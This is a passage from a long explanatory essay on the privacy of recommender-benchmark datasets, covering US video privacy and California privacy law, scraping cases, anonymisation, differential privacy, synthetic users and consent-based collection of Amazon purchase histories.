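A company can avoid liability by getting the customer's informed, written consent, which the customer may give online. The consent form must be separate from any other legal or financial terms, so accepting a site's terms of use is not enough. Customers can consent to a single disclosure or to disclosures over up to two years, and they must have a clear way to withdraw. The two-year option was added in 2013. When Netflix released its data in 2006, the law required consent at the time of the disclosure, so Netflix would have needed new consent from every subscriber in the file.

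A court may award a customer's actual losses or $2,500, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and legal costs. The customer must sue within two years of the disclosure or of discovering it.

The Act covers sales as well as rentals, but only of videos, because Congress was reacting to a leak of film titles. An early version of the bill would have protected library records too, but the Senate committee dropped that part. The limit can look arbitrary when one shop sells everything, since the Act covers its customers' video purchases but not their other purchases.

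| Record | Does the Act protect it? |
|---|---|
| Film rented from Netflix | Yes, if the release identifies the renter |
| DVD bought from Amazon | Yes, on the same condition |
| Film rated on MovieLens | Probably not, because MovieLens doesn't rent, sell or deliver films |
| Prenatal vitamins bought from Amazon | No |
| Guide to divorce bought from Amazon | No, unless it is a video |

Some states go a little further. Michigan's version also covers books and music, for example, but it would not help with the vitamins.

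### Whether a number identifies anyone

Doe v. Netflix left open whether a list of films "identifies a person" when it is stored under a code instead of a name. Courts have since disagreed on this in cases where websites sent viewing data to Facebook or analytics companies.

The federal appeals courts for the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits treat information as identifying someone only if an ordinary person could readily use it to do so. In Solomon v. Flipps Media, a streaming service sent Facebook the titles of videos together with the viewer's Facebook ID, all inside computer code. Inside Class Actions' *Second Circuit Affirms VPPA Dismissal* (2025) reports that the court found no violation of the Video Privacy Protection Act. According to the National Law Review, the court reasoned in part that the Act punishes only knowing disclosure, so liability should not depend on circumstances outside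 the company's control.

The First Circuit instead asks whether the company could reasonably foresee that the recipient would identify the viewer. The plaintiff's lawyers in Solomon preferred that test. In their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Herrera, Cormier and colleagues, 2025), they argued that under the ordinary-person test Bork's video clerk could have escaped the law by sending the list in a simple code that the reporter could read. The objection is good because the harm in that example is the one Congress wanted to prevent. On 8 December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Solomon v. Flipps Media, Inc*, 2025), so both tests remain in use.

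Jane Doe would probably lose under the ordinary-person test, which now binds federal courts in California. Most people could not identify a subscriber from a coded list of film ratings. Her best reply would be that a former partner who remembers a few films she watched is an ordinary person too. But courts that use this test look mainly at what the company disclosed, not at what a particular recipient knows.

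Her chances would be better under the First Circuit's test, particularly in a challenge to the second contest. Netflix could say that it had not foreseen the attack in October 2006, but by August 2009 it had the published paper describing the attack, and it planned to add age, gender and ZIP code to the data.

Netflix would have had other defences. Members can rate films they saw at a cinema or a friend's house, so a rating doesn't prove that someone obtained the film from Netflix. The lawsuit also came more than three years after Netflix released the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov had posted a draft of their attack within weeks of the release, and the press had covered it by 4 December 2007, more than two years before the lawsuit. The plaintiffs could have answered that few film renters read security news.

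Plaintiffs in a similar federal case today would also have to show that they had suffered a concrete harm. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue in federal court without one, even when a statute gives them a right to damages. Publishing someone's film history under her name would very likely count as a concrete harm, but it is much less certain that publishing it under a number would count if nobody ever identified her.

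### Salazar v. Paramount Global

The Supreme Court is now considering the Act for the first time, but on a different point: whether a newsletter subscriber is a "consumer" under the Act. A subscriber to the online newsletter of 247Sports, a sports news site owned by Paramount, says Paramount told Facebook which videos he had watched on the site. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* (2026) explains that the Sixth Circuit threw out his case because he had subscribed to a newsletter and not to audiovisual material. Two appeals courts read "consumer" narrowly, while two others include anyone who buys or subscribes to anything from a video provider.

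The justices heard the case on 14 October 2026, and reporters' impressions differed. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought they would probably side with the subscriber, perhaps with limits. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasised that several seemed wary of a flood of lawsuits. Kunzelman quotes Justice Elena Kagan telling Paramount's lawyer that companies could simply get consent or stop selling people's information. The Supreme Court's docket, *Michael Salazar, Petitioner v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports* (2025), listed no decision as of 20 November.

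Retailers are worried about the outcome. In *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), the Retail Litigation Center argues that the Act should remain limited to people who buy, rent or subscribe to audiovisual content, and complains of lawsuits over routine product videos on retailers' websites.

A win for the subscriber would let more people sue, but the Act would still protect only information about specific video materials or services. Someone who bought only a tent from a shop that also sells DVDs might become a "consumer", but the Act would not protect the record of that purchase. The ruling is also unlikely to settle whether a coded history identifies anyone, because the Court did not take up that question.

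### Public and deidentified information in California

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has applied since 2020. Its definition of personal information expressly includes records of products that people bought or considered buying. Californians can ask a business what information it holds about them, have some of it deleted, and stop the business from selling it.

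Two large exceptions in the law matter for benchmarks. Information is "publicly available", and so not personal, if a business reasonably believes that the person lawfully made it available to the general public. A signed review on an open product page probably qualifies. The exception also covers information that the person told someone who then disclosed it, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. If user 5520's father told her about his stroke, her review of the bed rail may make the stroke publicly available information in California, though not under the GDPR.

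Conclusions that a business draws from public reviews may still count as personal information, according to a 2022 opinion by California's Attorney General. A data broker that used the reviews to label user 5520 as pregnant might have to disclose that label if she asked, even though it would not have to disclose the reviews themselves.

The other exception is for "deidentified" information, which nobody can reasonably link to a particular consumer or use to infer things about one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the information deidentified, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. If a Californian shop published its customers' purchase histories with codes in place of names, sparsity would make the first requirement hard to meet, and offering the histories for open download without a contract would fail the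 last. The arrangement Netflix promised the FTC, with named researchers and contractual limits, comes much closer to qualifying.

These rules do not bind most of the laboratories that publish benchmarks. The California law covers only for-profit organisations that are fairly large or deal heavily in personal data. It therefore excludes state universities, such as the University of California, San Diego, and private non-profit universities. Many other states also exempt universities, though a few, including Colorado, cover many private non-profits. The FTC's power over non-profits is also limited.

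Even against a company, Californians can sue under this law only over certain data breaches. For other violations, they can only complain to the Attorney General or the state's privacy agency.

### Crawling against a site's terms

Scraping a site that bans robots might violate the law on computer access, a contract with the site, or neither. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute on computer access, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding one's authorized access. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed into that part of the system, whatever his purpose.

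In the leading case on crawling, hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that this probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, since anyone could view the profiles without a password. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction and was not final. Crawling that is lawful under the Act can still breach a contract. A judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop.

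Sandvig v. Barr (2020) may be the most relevant case for researchers. Academics wanted to create fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination, and a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that merely breaking the sites' terms would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Contract claims depend on whether the crawler's operator agreed to the site's terms. Someone who creates an account normally clicks to accept them, but someone who crawls public pages without logging in may not have accepted them. In Meta v. Bright Data (January 2024), a judge ruled for a company that sold scraped data, because Meta's terms did not prohibit collecting public data while logged out. Amazon's current terms are broader and are written to cover anyone who uses its site, so the result might differ if Amazon could show that the operator knew of them.

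Another argument is that a site can't use contract law to control text that belongs to its users. A judge accepted a version of this in X Corp. v. Bright Data (May 2024), reasoning that X did not own its users' posts and was trying to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the federal one. Review sites are in much the same position. Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts over copied material, so the question is not settled.

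Most newer lawsuits involve AI companies. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly breaking its terms by scraping users' posts. That October it sued several other companies, including Perplexity, under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical barriers. That ban could matter for review datasets if shops put more reviews behind such barriers, but it would do little about reviews that laboratories have already copied.

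All of these claims belong to the website. A reviewer can't normally sue a laboratory because its crawler broke Amazon's rules.

### A Netflix subscriber and an Amazon reviewer

The table compares a subscriber in the Netflix Prize file with user 5520, assuming she lives in California and that a university there crawled her Amazon reviews.

| Possible claim | Netflix subscriber | User 5520 |
|---|---|---|
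| Video Privacy Protection Act | Arguable in 2006, though weak under the ordinary-person test, and almost certainly too late now | None, because the university isn't a video provider |
| California's privacy law | None, because it came later | None against the university |
| Broken privacy promise by the company | Possible, if Netflix's policy ruled out the release and the subscriber suffered a loss | Weak, because Amazon didn't release the dataset and its terms allow wide sharing |
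| Breach of a ban on crawling | Not relevant | Amazon's claim, not hers |
| Copyright | None in a star rating | Possible for the text of her reviews |

Her copyright claim has a legal basis but would be of limited practical use. She gave Amazon a licence but kept ownership of what she wrote, so the university copied her work without her permission. She would have to register the reviews with the US Copyright Office before suing. Unless she had registered them before the copying began, she could recover only her actual losses or the university's profits from the copying, both probably close to nothing. The university would argue that using reviews to test software is fair use. That argument may well succeed for training a model but is harder to make for posting the full text. A state university would also be immune from copyright damages in federal court under Allen v. Cooper (2020), though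 a court might still order its officials to stop.

Copyright also protects only her wording. It would not stop anyone from publishing which products she bought and when she reviewed them, which is what her former husband would use to find her. Her father couldn't claim copyright, because he didn't write the review. He might claim that the university had publicised a private fact about him, but he would have to explain how a file that doesn't name him could do that after his daughter had already told Amazon's customers.

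## Altering the data before release

Once a dataset is public, user 5520 can do little about it, so her best protection is the changes the publisher makes before release. The publisher could give her a new code, make her dates less precise, combine her records with those of similar shoppers, or replace them with an invented shopper's. Stronger changes usually remove more of the information a benchmark needs.

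### New codes

Hashing account identifiers protects people less than it seems to. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same identifier gets the same hash, so an outsider with a list of public profile identifiers could hash them all and look for matches. Replacing the identifiers with random numbers prevents this if the publisher destroys the list that connects the numbers to accounts. The random numbers don't reduce a recommender's accuracy, because the data still shows which purchases belong together. But that grouping also lets user 5520's former husband find her by what she bought.

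Giving each person a different code in every product category would hinder him more. He would know she was one of the 40 people who reviewed the picture book, but he couldn't use the bed rail to tell which one. Tests that use one category at a time would give the same scores as before, but researchers could no longer test whether someone's books help to predict their toys. The protection would be partial, because her three books would still share a code and he might still link the categories by her writing style.

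### Fewer people and vaguer dates

Publishing only a sample of customers, as Netflix did, lowers the chance that a particular person is in the file. It does little to protect the people who are in the file if an attacker knows enough about them. It also leaves fewer buyers for each product, which matters most for products that few people bought.

Less precise dates help protect everyone in the dataset. Amazon Reviews 2023 has 571.5 million reviews spread over about 860 million seconds, which averages less than one review per second. A company with its own log of people's online activity could therefore come close to identifying a reviewer from an exact posting time alone. Rounding times to the day removes most of that risk. Rounding days to months makes each dated clue about a person up to 30 times less useful for singling them out, and two such clues together up to 900 times less useful.

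Releasing only the month of each review, instead of the exact time, has little effect on most tests. If the publisher numbers each person's reviews in order, researchers can still hide the last one, and they can use the month to split everyone's history at the same point. The change has a large effect only on methods that use the exact gaps between purchases.

Making dates less precise only raises the number of ratings or purchases an attacker must already know to identify someone. Narayanan and Shmatikov could single out most Netflix records without any dates, and de Montjoye and colleagues could single out most shoppers in card payment records even after making those records less precise.

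### Shorter histories

Publishers can also release fewer of each person's purchases. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, tested recommenders that used only some of each user's interactions. They found that the average loss of accuracy might not be substantial, but some users lost much more than others. The average loss can therefore be small even when a recommender has stopped working for people with unusual tastes. Han and colleagues' Amazon results also suggest that a short history is often enough, though their film results do not.

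Suppose the publisher kept three consecutive reviews from each person, the minimum for training, tuning and testing, and chose them at random. User 5520 has eight reviews, so the publisher could keep any of six fragments. Only one contains both the picture book and the bed rail, the two purchases her former husband remembers best. The third item in that fragment is the nappies, so he would learn nothing about the divorce.

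This protects her better than making the dates less precise, and it may have little effect on tests where recent purchases matter most. Researchers who study how tastes change over years would need a different dataset.

### Fewer words

Minimisation can also mean removing text from reviews. Stax and Slokom deleted all nouns, pronouns, verbs and numerals from two sets of Amazon reviews, which removed about 70% of the words. They then tested a simple recommender that represented each product by the words in its reviews and suggested products similar to those a user had already rated. In each test, it ranked the right product among 100 others. A random order would put the right product in the top ten 9.9% of the time.

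| What the recommender used | Recall@10, office products | Recall@10, health and personal care |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 12.3% | 21.9% |
| Reviews with half the words removed at random | 12.7% | 21.4% |
| Reviews without nouns, pronouns, verbs and numerals | 14.9% | 30.1% |
| Number of reviews only (most popular first) | 10.0% | 26.9% |

Removing words didn't lower the scores, and removing particular types of word raised them. But this recommender was too weak to show that the words were unnecessary. With full reviews, it scored close to chance on office products and did worse on health products than a list of the most popular items. Removing a random half of the text barely changed its scores, which suggests that it wasn't getting much from the text. Removing words might lower a modern language model's scores far more.

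The deletion also misses some sensitive words. It would remove "father" and "stroke" from user 5520's bed rail review, but adjectives such as "pregnant" and "diabetic" would stay. It would also ruin the newer benchmarks in which a model has to write a person's review, because the reference answers would be unreadable.

Stax and Slokom regard their experiment as a demonstration and propose less drastic methods. Software could look for sensitive words in context and replace them with general ones, such as "relative" for "father", or summarise the review without the personal details. Either method would keep "battery" in a review of a torch. But both depend on software recognising what is sensitive, and a small town's name may look harmless until someone combines it with an illness.

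A newer approach deliberately changes the meaning of the text. *PGPO* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to replace the terms that describe an item with different terms from the same category, while keeping similar items similar. The aim is to stop attackers from reconstructing the original words from a recommender's embeddings. On MovieLens-1M and a set of Amazon books, recommendations stayed close to the best achievable quality. The method covers product descriptions, which are usually public anyway, but not reviews. For benchmarks, it might be more useful against contamination than for privacy, because a model that has memorised MovieLens's film list would no longer recognise the films.

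### Groups with identical records

A dataset is k-anonymous if every record is identical to at least k − 1 others in all the fields an outsider might know. An attacker who finds the right group then has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right person.

An attacker might know any item in a purchase history, so each person's whole history has to match someone else's. If two viewers have each rated 100 films, with 20 in common, the publisher could delete the films they don't share, which destroys 80% of the data. Or it could give both of them all 180 films, 80 of which each person never rated. Matching larger groups distorts the data more, because five people have fewer films in common than two.

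In *Recommendation with k-anonymized Ratings*, Sakuma and Osame (2017) reply that the damage can be smaller than it looks. They put similar MovieLens users into groups of at least k and gave everyone in a group the same averaged ratings. For example, if two people in a group of five had rated a film, all five received the average of those two ratings.

They then predicted ratings for new users, who were not in the altered file but supplied a few ratings of their own. With groups of up to ten, the predictions were better than those from the unaltered ratings. On MovieLens-1M, new users had to supply at least six ratings before the method did better than giving everyone each film's average. The researchers think averaging helped because it filled in blanks, which gave the recommender more ratings for judging how similar two films were. When they instead personalised the predictions to a whole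 group, the error grew with k.

This is good evidence that k-anonymised ratings can be used to train a recommender to recognise similar films, but much weaker evidence that they can serve as a benchmark. The experiment measured errors in predicted stars, and the averaged records can't be used to test next-item recommendation because they contain no order and no individual's last purchase.

The privacy guarantee also has gaps. Sakuma and Osame point out that if one member of a group later gives the recommender their own ratings, the recommender can subtract those ratings from the group's average, which leaves the others in a group of k − 1. A group's record can also reveal a secret even when no one can single out a member. If the record for user 5520's group of five includes the guide to divorce, her former husband learns that at least one of the five reviewed it.

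### Differential privacy and the meaning of ε

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is published. It does not depend on guessing what an attacker knows. The publisher adds random noise to a calculation, M. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

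P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A small ε means the results would look almost the same whatever that person had done. Many methods add a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side, which allows a small chance that the guarantee fails.

The factor e^ε also limits how much an attacker can learn. Suppose user 5520's former husband thinks there is a 10% chance that she bought a guide to divorce. The table shows how high the published results could raise his estimate.

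| ε for the whole person | e^ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |
| 20 | 485 million | Practically certain |

These are upper limits, and real attacks often achieve much less. But when ε is 10 or 20, the mathematical guarantee is weak, so people have to rely on attackers falling short of the limit.

### One rating or one person

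Researchers can apply the same definition to two datasets that differ in a single rating. This version is much easier to satisfy, and the guarantees in papers that report the same ε may differ greatly. If a method protects each rating at ε = 0.1, changing one rating can alter the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.1. Changing all 200 of one person's ratings can raise that factor to the 200th power, or e^20. By this rule, called basic composition, the guarantee for the person is only ε = 20.

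If the publisher randomises each rating independently, a tighter calculation that allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure lowers the figure to about 9, which is still a weak guarantee.

Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021) note in *Private Alternating Least Squares* that one person's ratings tend to be correlated and can together serve as a fingerprint. Hiding any single rating leaves the fingerprint largely intact, so preventing re-identification requires protecting all of a person's ratings together.

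### The cost of private training

The best-known early test used the Netflix Prize data. *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (Mironov and McSherry, 2009) adapted several of the contest's leading methods, splitting each into two parts. The first part used everyone's ratings, with noise added, to learn which films people tended to like together. The second used each person's own ratings, without noise, to make that person's recommendations. The private versions still beat Netflix's own software.

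That success depended on protecting each rating separately. When later researchers required the method to protect all of a person's ratings together, it did worse than predicting the same average rating for every film, according to results that Chien and colleagues reproduce for the 400 most popular MovieLens films.

Chien and colleagues did much better. They limited each person's influence on the noisy part of the training to at most 50 ratings. On the ten-million-rating MovieLens dataset, the typical error was 0.785 stars without privacy and 0.854 with a guarantee of ε = 10 per person, an increase of about 9%. The limit of 50 ratings alone raised the error to 0.812, so noise caused only part of the increase. Netflix paid a million dollars for a 10% improvement, so 9% is a considerable loss of accuracy for a guarantee that is still loose.

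Each film gets the same amount of noise, which hardly matters for a film with 50,000 ratings but can obscure the ratings of a film with 20. Chien and colleagues partly made up for this by favoring the least popular films each person had rated when choosing the 50 ratings, but they still had to leave the films with the fewest ratings out of training.

Public information can reduce the loss of accuracy because it needs no added noise. *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features* (2023) describes a method that also learned from public details of each film, and reports that this helped most when the privacy requirement was strict. The public data can include ratings from users who choose to publish them. *Private Learning with Public Features* (2023) reports a further reduction in error of 0.025 stars at ε = 1 per person, on a benchmark where researchers consider an improvement of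 0.004 significant.

In *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, Parsarad and Wagner (2025) trained four recommenders on MovieLens-1M and Yelp data, adding noise at each training step. The best of them, a neural network, lost less than 10% of its ranking quality at ε ≈ 1. But the noise protects one training example at a time, and for this network an example is a single interaction. The average MovieLens user in the experiment had 138 interactions, so the guarantee for a whole person is far weaker than ε ≈ 1.

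The worst performer of the four compresses each person's whole history before making recommendations, so each training example is probably one person's entire history. It may have done badly partly because it was providing a much stronger privacy guarantee at the same ε.

With privacy protection, two simpler recommenders lost more accuracy for people with niche tastes than for others. These people are also the easiest to identify, so recommendations may worsen most for those who most need the protection. Training can also take much longer. On the Yelp data, one round of training for the neural network took about 28 seconds without privacy protection and 21 minutes with it.

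### Adding noise to the histories themselves

A privately trained model protects customers against people who query the model or study its recommendations, but it doesn't give other researchers any histories to test on. For a benchmark, the noise has to go into the histories themselves, which makes them much less useful because they are so sparse.

In one method that Parsarad and Wagner describe, the publisher flips a weighted coin for each item. With ε = 1 per film, each film a person rated has a 73% chance of staying in their record, and each film they didn't rate has a 27% chance of being added. The average person in MovieLens-1M rated 166 of the 3,706 films. Their altered record would contain about 121 of those and about 950 films they had never rated. In a shop with a million products, the same method would make every customer appear to have bought about 269,000 of them.

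Müllner, Kowald and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, kept the histories at their original length. They left each rating alone with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise replaced it with a random rating of a random film. They measured the average error of a recommender trained on the altered ratings, and how well a separate model could guess each user's gender. Random guessing would score 50% on this second measure.

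| ε, as reported | Ratings replaced | Average error in stars | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 0.686 | 74.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.699 | 74.4% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.722 | 72.7% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.757 | 71.8% |

Replacing almost half the ratings made recommendations 10% less accurate but barely hid anyone's gender. The results on a second dataset, of book ratings, are too erratic to be of much use. The error fell by 37% at ε = 2 and rose by 28% at ε = 0.1. The researchers suggest that moderate noise stopped the model from learning accidental patterns, but a poorly tuned baseline would also explain such a large improvement.

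The reported ε also overstates the protection. Suppose the altered file shows that someone gave an obscure film five stars. If the rating is real, it had about a 52% chance of surviving. If the person had rated a different film, the software would have had to replace that rating and pick this film and number of stars at random from about 17,700 possibilities, a chance of about 1 in 37,000. The entry is therefore nearly 20,000 times more likely if the rating is real, while ε = 0.1 allows a factor of only 1.1. Under the usual definition, ε is about 9.9 for each rating. An attacker who knew ten of someone's films would still find about five of them in the record.

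When Müllner and colleagues randomised only the 70% of each person's ratings that most strongly suggested their gender, gender guesses were less accurate than when they randomised every rating. This is a sensible defence against inferring one trait, but the publisher has to know everyone's gender first. It is a poor defence against re-identification because, even at ε = 0.1, about half of the ratings in that 70% would stay unchanged, so the average person would still have about 110 genuine ratings in the file.

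### What noise does to a ranking of methods

A company cares about how good its recommendations are, while a benchmark mainly has to rank methods in the right order. Parsarad and Wagner's results make it doubtful that noisy data would preserve that order, because their four recommenders lost very different amounts. The order would stay the same if noise lowered every score by the same proportion. A laboratory that compared methods on noisy data might choose the one that tolerates noise best.

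Altering the hidden items also makes methods harder to compare. If a publisher replaced 48% of these items with random films, methods could predict the replacements only by luck. Every score would fall by about half, as would the gaps between methods. Even if training were unaffected, researchers would need about twice as many test users to detect the same difference. That is feasible with Amazon's millions of reviewers, but harder with MovieLens-1M, which has only 6,040 users.

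### Invented users

Synthetic data replaces real people's records with invented ones. A generator can learn patterns from real histories and produce new histories, or a language model can simulate a customer with a given personality and tastes.

The best result for this approach comes from *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026), which trained four standard recommenders, including SASRec, on either synthetic or real histories and tested them on real users. All four did better after training on the synthetic histories, possibly because these contained fewer accidental purchases. The test covered only items that appeared in both sets of training data, so it didn't penalise the synthetic data for missing products. It still needed real people's histories.

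There is less evidence that methods rank in the same order when the test users are also invented. *SimUSER* (2025) tested three recommenders on users simulated by a language model and got the same order as with real MovieLens data, with similar scores. But a random ranking of three recommenders would match one time in six. A convincing test would include dozens of methods, some nearly tied, because researchers use benchmarks to settle such comparisons.

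*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that search systems generally scored higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, and that systems based only on GPT models seemed to benefit particularly. If something similar happens with recommenders, a benchmark with users simulated by language models might favour recommenders built on language models, which many researchers now want to test.

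Synthetic shoppers can also vary less than real ones. In the synthetic data made for *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026), the most popular 1% of items received 51% of all interactions, a larger share than in either of the real datasets used for comparison. The most active synthetic users had only about twice as many interactions as the typical one, because the researchers had limited how much data they generated. The lack of very heavy users helps privacy, since long histories are the easiest to identify, but it also means the benchmark can't show how a method performs for a shop's most active customers.

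Invented users don't guarantee privacy either. A generator trained on real histories can copy them, as other models do. If it produces a shopper who bought the same Polish–English picture book, adult bed rail and guide to divorce as user 5520, a new code and slightly different dates won't protect user 5520. Publishers can look for copying by training the generator on half of the real histories and measuring whether its invented users resemble that half more closely than the other. This test would catch widespread copying but could easily miss the copying of one person's history.

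Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee. Dick, Epasto and Javanmard (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs*, used it to publish data about a Google browser feature that told advertisers which broad topics a person seemed interested in. They calculated many noisy statistics about how people's topics changed over time, then invented users to fit them. Because the invented users were generated from the noisy statistics, the guarantee covers them however many are produced. The researchers wanted others to study how easily someone could re-identify people, and the released data closely matched the real data on that measure.

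This would be much harder for a shop, which has millions of products where the browser had a few hundred topics. Suppose the shop counts how many customers bought each pair of products, using at most ten purchases per customer. One customer can then affect 45 pairs. To protect that customer at ε = 1, the standard method adds noise with an average size of at least 45 to every count. The noise hides the pairing of a bed rail and a guide to divorce, which only user 5520 bought. It also hides the pairing of a tent and a specialist stove, which 20 hikers bought together and which is the kind of link a good recommender should find.

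Publishers could reduce the problem by releasing synthetic histories for training and a much smaller set of real ones for testing. Methods would be ranked on the real histories, so the synthetic ones would only need to contain enough information about the products for training. The people in the test set would still be exposed, but there might be few enough of them to ask for consent.

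## Collecting purchase histories with consent

Researchers can collect real purchase histories through data donation, in which people obtain their own records from a company and choose to share them. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024) collected Amazon histories this way and tested what made customers agree. They later used the same data to study what purchases reveal about gender, smoking and other traits.

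### How the researchers asked

Between November 2022 and March 2023, the researchers recruited adults through Prolific and CloudResearch, two websites that pay people to take part in studies. Participants learned at the start that they would download their order history, that the researchers would later ask them to share it, and that they would earn $1.50 whether or not they agreed. They also read that shared data might become public, and that someone who knew a few of their purchases might identify them.

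Each participant downloaded a file from Amazon's order history page and opened it in the survey. Software in the participant's browser kept only the order date, price, quantity, product title, product code, category and the state Amazon had shipped to. It removed everything else, including payment details and street addresses. No purchase data left the computer unless the participant clicked "Consent to share".

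People who declined had also downloaded their file, so they were refusing to share it, not avoiding the work of downloading it. Some people may have agreed partly because they had already spent several minutes getting the file.

### What made people share

The researchers randomly assigned participants to ten versions of the final request. Half saw every row they would hand over, and the other half saw only the field names. Within each half, people received one of three bonuses for sharing, an appeal to the public good, or nothing extra.

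| Offer | Shared after seeing field names only | Shared after seeing their own purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 76.3% | 77.9% |
| Appeal to the public good | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| $0.05 | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| $0.20 | 76.5% | 83.4% |
| $0.50 | 83.0% | 88.8% |

Of the 6,325 people who completed the survey, 79.4% shared their data. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, Berke and colleagues found that showing people their own purchases multiplied the odds of sharing by 1.45, and offering a $0.50 bonus multiplied them by 1.79. Odds are the number who agree divided by the number who refuse, so the share of people who agreed rose by less than these figures suggest. Showing people their purchases raised it from about 77% to 82% overall. Among people offered nothing extra, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points, which could be chance.

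The 79.4% also overstates how willing Amazon customers are in general, because everyone who reached the final request had already joined a study about their purchases. Of the 21,892 responses to a short screening survey, 14,010 came from people who were eligible and interested, and the researchers ended with about 5,000 histories.

The researchers asked the roughly 1,300 people who declined whether they would hypothetically share for more money. About a quarter of them, or 5.2% of all participants, said they would not share for any amount. Another 641 people named their own price, with a median of $24.

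Real bonuses increased sharing about six times as much per dollar as hypothetical ones. Berke and colleagues connect this to the "privacy paradox", the idea that people claim to value privacy more than their behaviour shows. But only people who had just refused to share received the hypothetical offers, and they may have wanted to stay consistent, so part of the gap could come from the order of the questions.

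### Views on other uses of purchase data

At the end of the survey, 58% of participants said researchers should be able to use purchase data. Only 23% said the US Census Bureau should be able to use it, and 50% said it should not. About 47% thought Amazon should not be able to sell their purchase data, and nearly all the rest would accept a sale only if they got part of the profit.

Women were more likely than men to share their histories, but less likely to approve of companies selling purchase data or the Census Bureau using it. People can therefore agree to one use of their purchase data and object to others, as the theory of contextual integrity would predict.

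The 58% figure is limited evidence of support for benchmarks. The question was about using the data to understand changes in society, such as those due to COVID-19, which may appeal to people more than improving a shop's recommendations. People who had shared their data had 3.8 times the odds of approving compared with those who had not, so support may be lower among customers who would never join such a study.

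### The published dataset

In *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024) released records of 1,850,717 purchases made by 5,027 people from 2018 to 2022. The median participant had made 232 purchases. A random code links each history to survey answers about the person's age, race, income, sexual orientation, drug use and health, and about events such as divorce or job loss.

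The file therefore reveals far more about each participant than Amazon Reviews 2023 does about its average reviewer. Consent makes the collection fairer without making participants harder to identify. The purchase histories were distinctive enough that the researchers used matching ones to find people who had signed up through both recruitment sites, and they dropped 200 duplicate responses.

The participants are also younger and more educated than US adults overall. People aged 55 or over make up 10.5% of the dataset, compared with 38.3% of US adults. About 61% of participants have a university degree, compared with 35% of US adults. Older people were more likely to decline to take part at the screening stage, which made the age imbalance worse.

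Researchers can partly correct for this because they know each participant's age and sex. But when Berke and colleagues selected a subset that matched the US population on both, only 1,326 people remained. The correction also assumes that a 70-year-old who takes paid online surveys shops like other 70-year-olds.

The participants' total spending had a correlation of 0.978 with Amazon's North American sales. This is weaker evidence of a representative sample than it seems, because both series grew over the period and peaked in the holiday season. Even a fairly unusual group of customers might have produced a high correlation.

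### People who share an account

About 30% of participants said other people used their Amazon account. Those people's purchases are in the dataset too, although only the participant agreed to share them. The survey's questions about diabetes, wheelchairs and drug use also covered anyone in the household or on the account, so a participant could disclose a partner's illness.

Researchers could ask everyone who uses an account for consent, or accept only accounts with a single user. The second option would still have left about 3,500 of the 5,027 people, and it would have made the data more accurate by tying each purchase to one shopper.

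### Copies outside the researchers' control

Berke and colleagues allow the dataset to be used only for research and forbid anyone to re-identify participants. But others have made copies. Gigasheet's *Five Years of Amazon Purchases* offers the data as a sample file for the company's software. *Amazon purchases*, a help page for an add-on to the statistics program R, describes a 300,000-row version that includes each buyer's race, income, and marijuana and alcohol use. If a participant withdrew consent and the researchers deleted that person's records, these copies would still include them.

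Participants knew that their data might become public, so the copies should surprise them less than finding their data in a crawled benchmark would. However, they agreed before language models made it easier to search for someone's identity, so a warning that was fair in 2022 may understate the risk in 2026. The researchers removed the recruitment sites' identifiers from the survey data, so they can't easily ask participants for consent again.

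### Newer datasets of shopping behaviour

Some newer datasets record how people shop as well as what they buy. For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recruited 84 people through participants' personal contacts and asked them to keep a browser extension installed for four weeks. The extension recorded clicks, scrolling and the Amazon pages they visited, and occasionally prompted them to explain an action they had just taken. Participants could earn up to $45. The final dataset has 692 shopping sessions by 51 people.

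The extension skipped login, account and checkout pages, and the researchers masked names, ZIP codes and addresses. But the dataset contains detailed profiles based on surveys and interviews about people's work, income, personality and daily life. Since participants recruited people they knew, some could probably recognise each other in the data.

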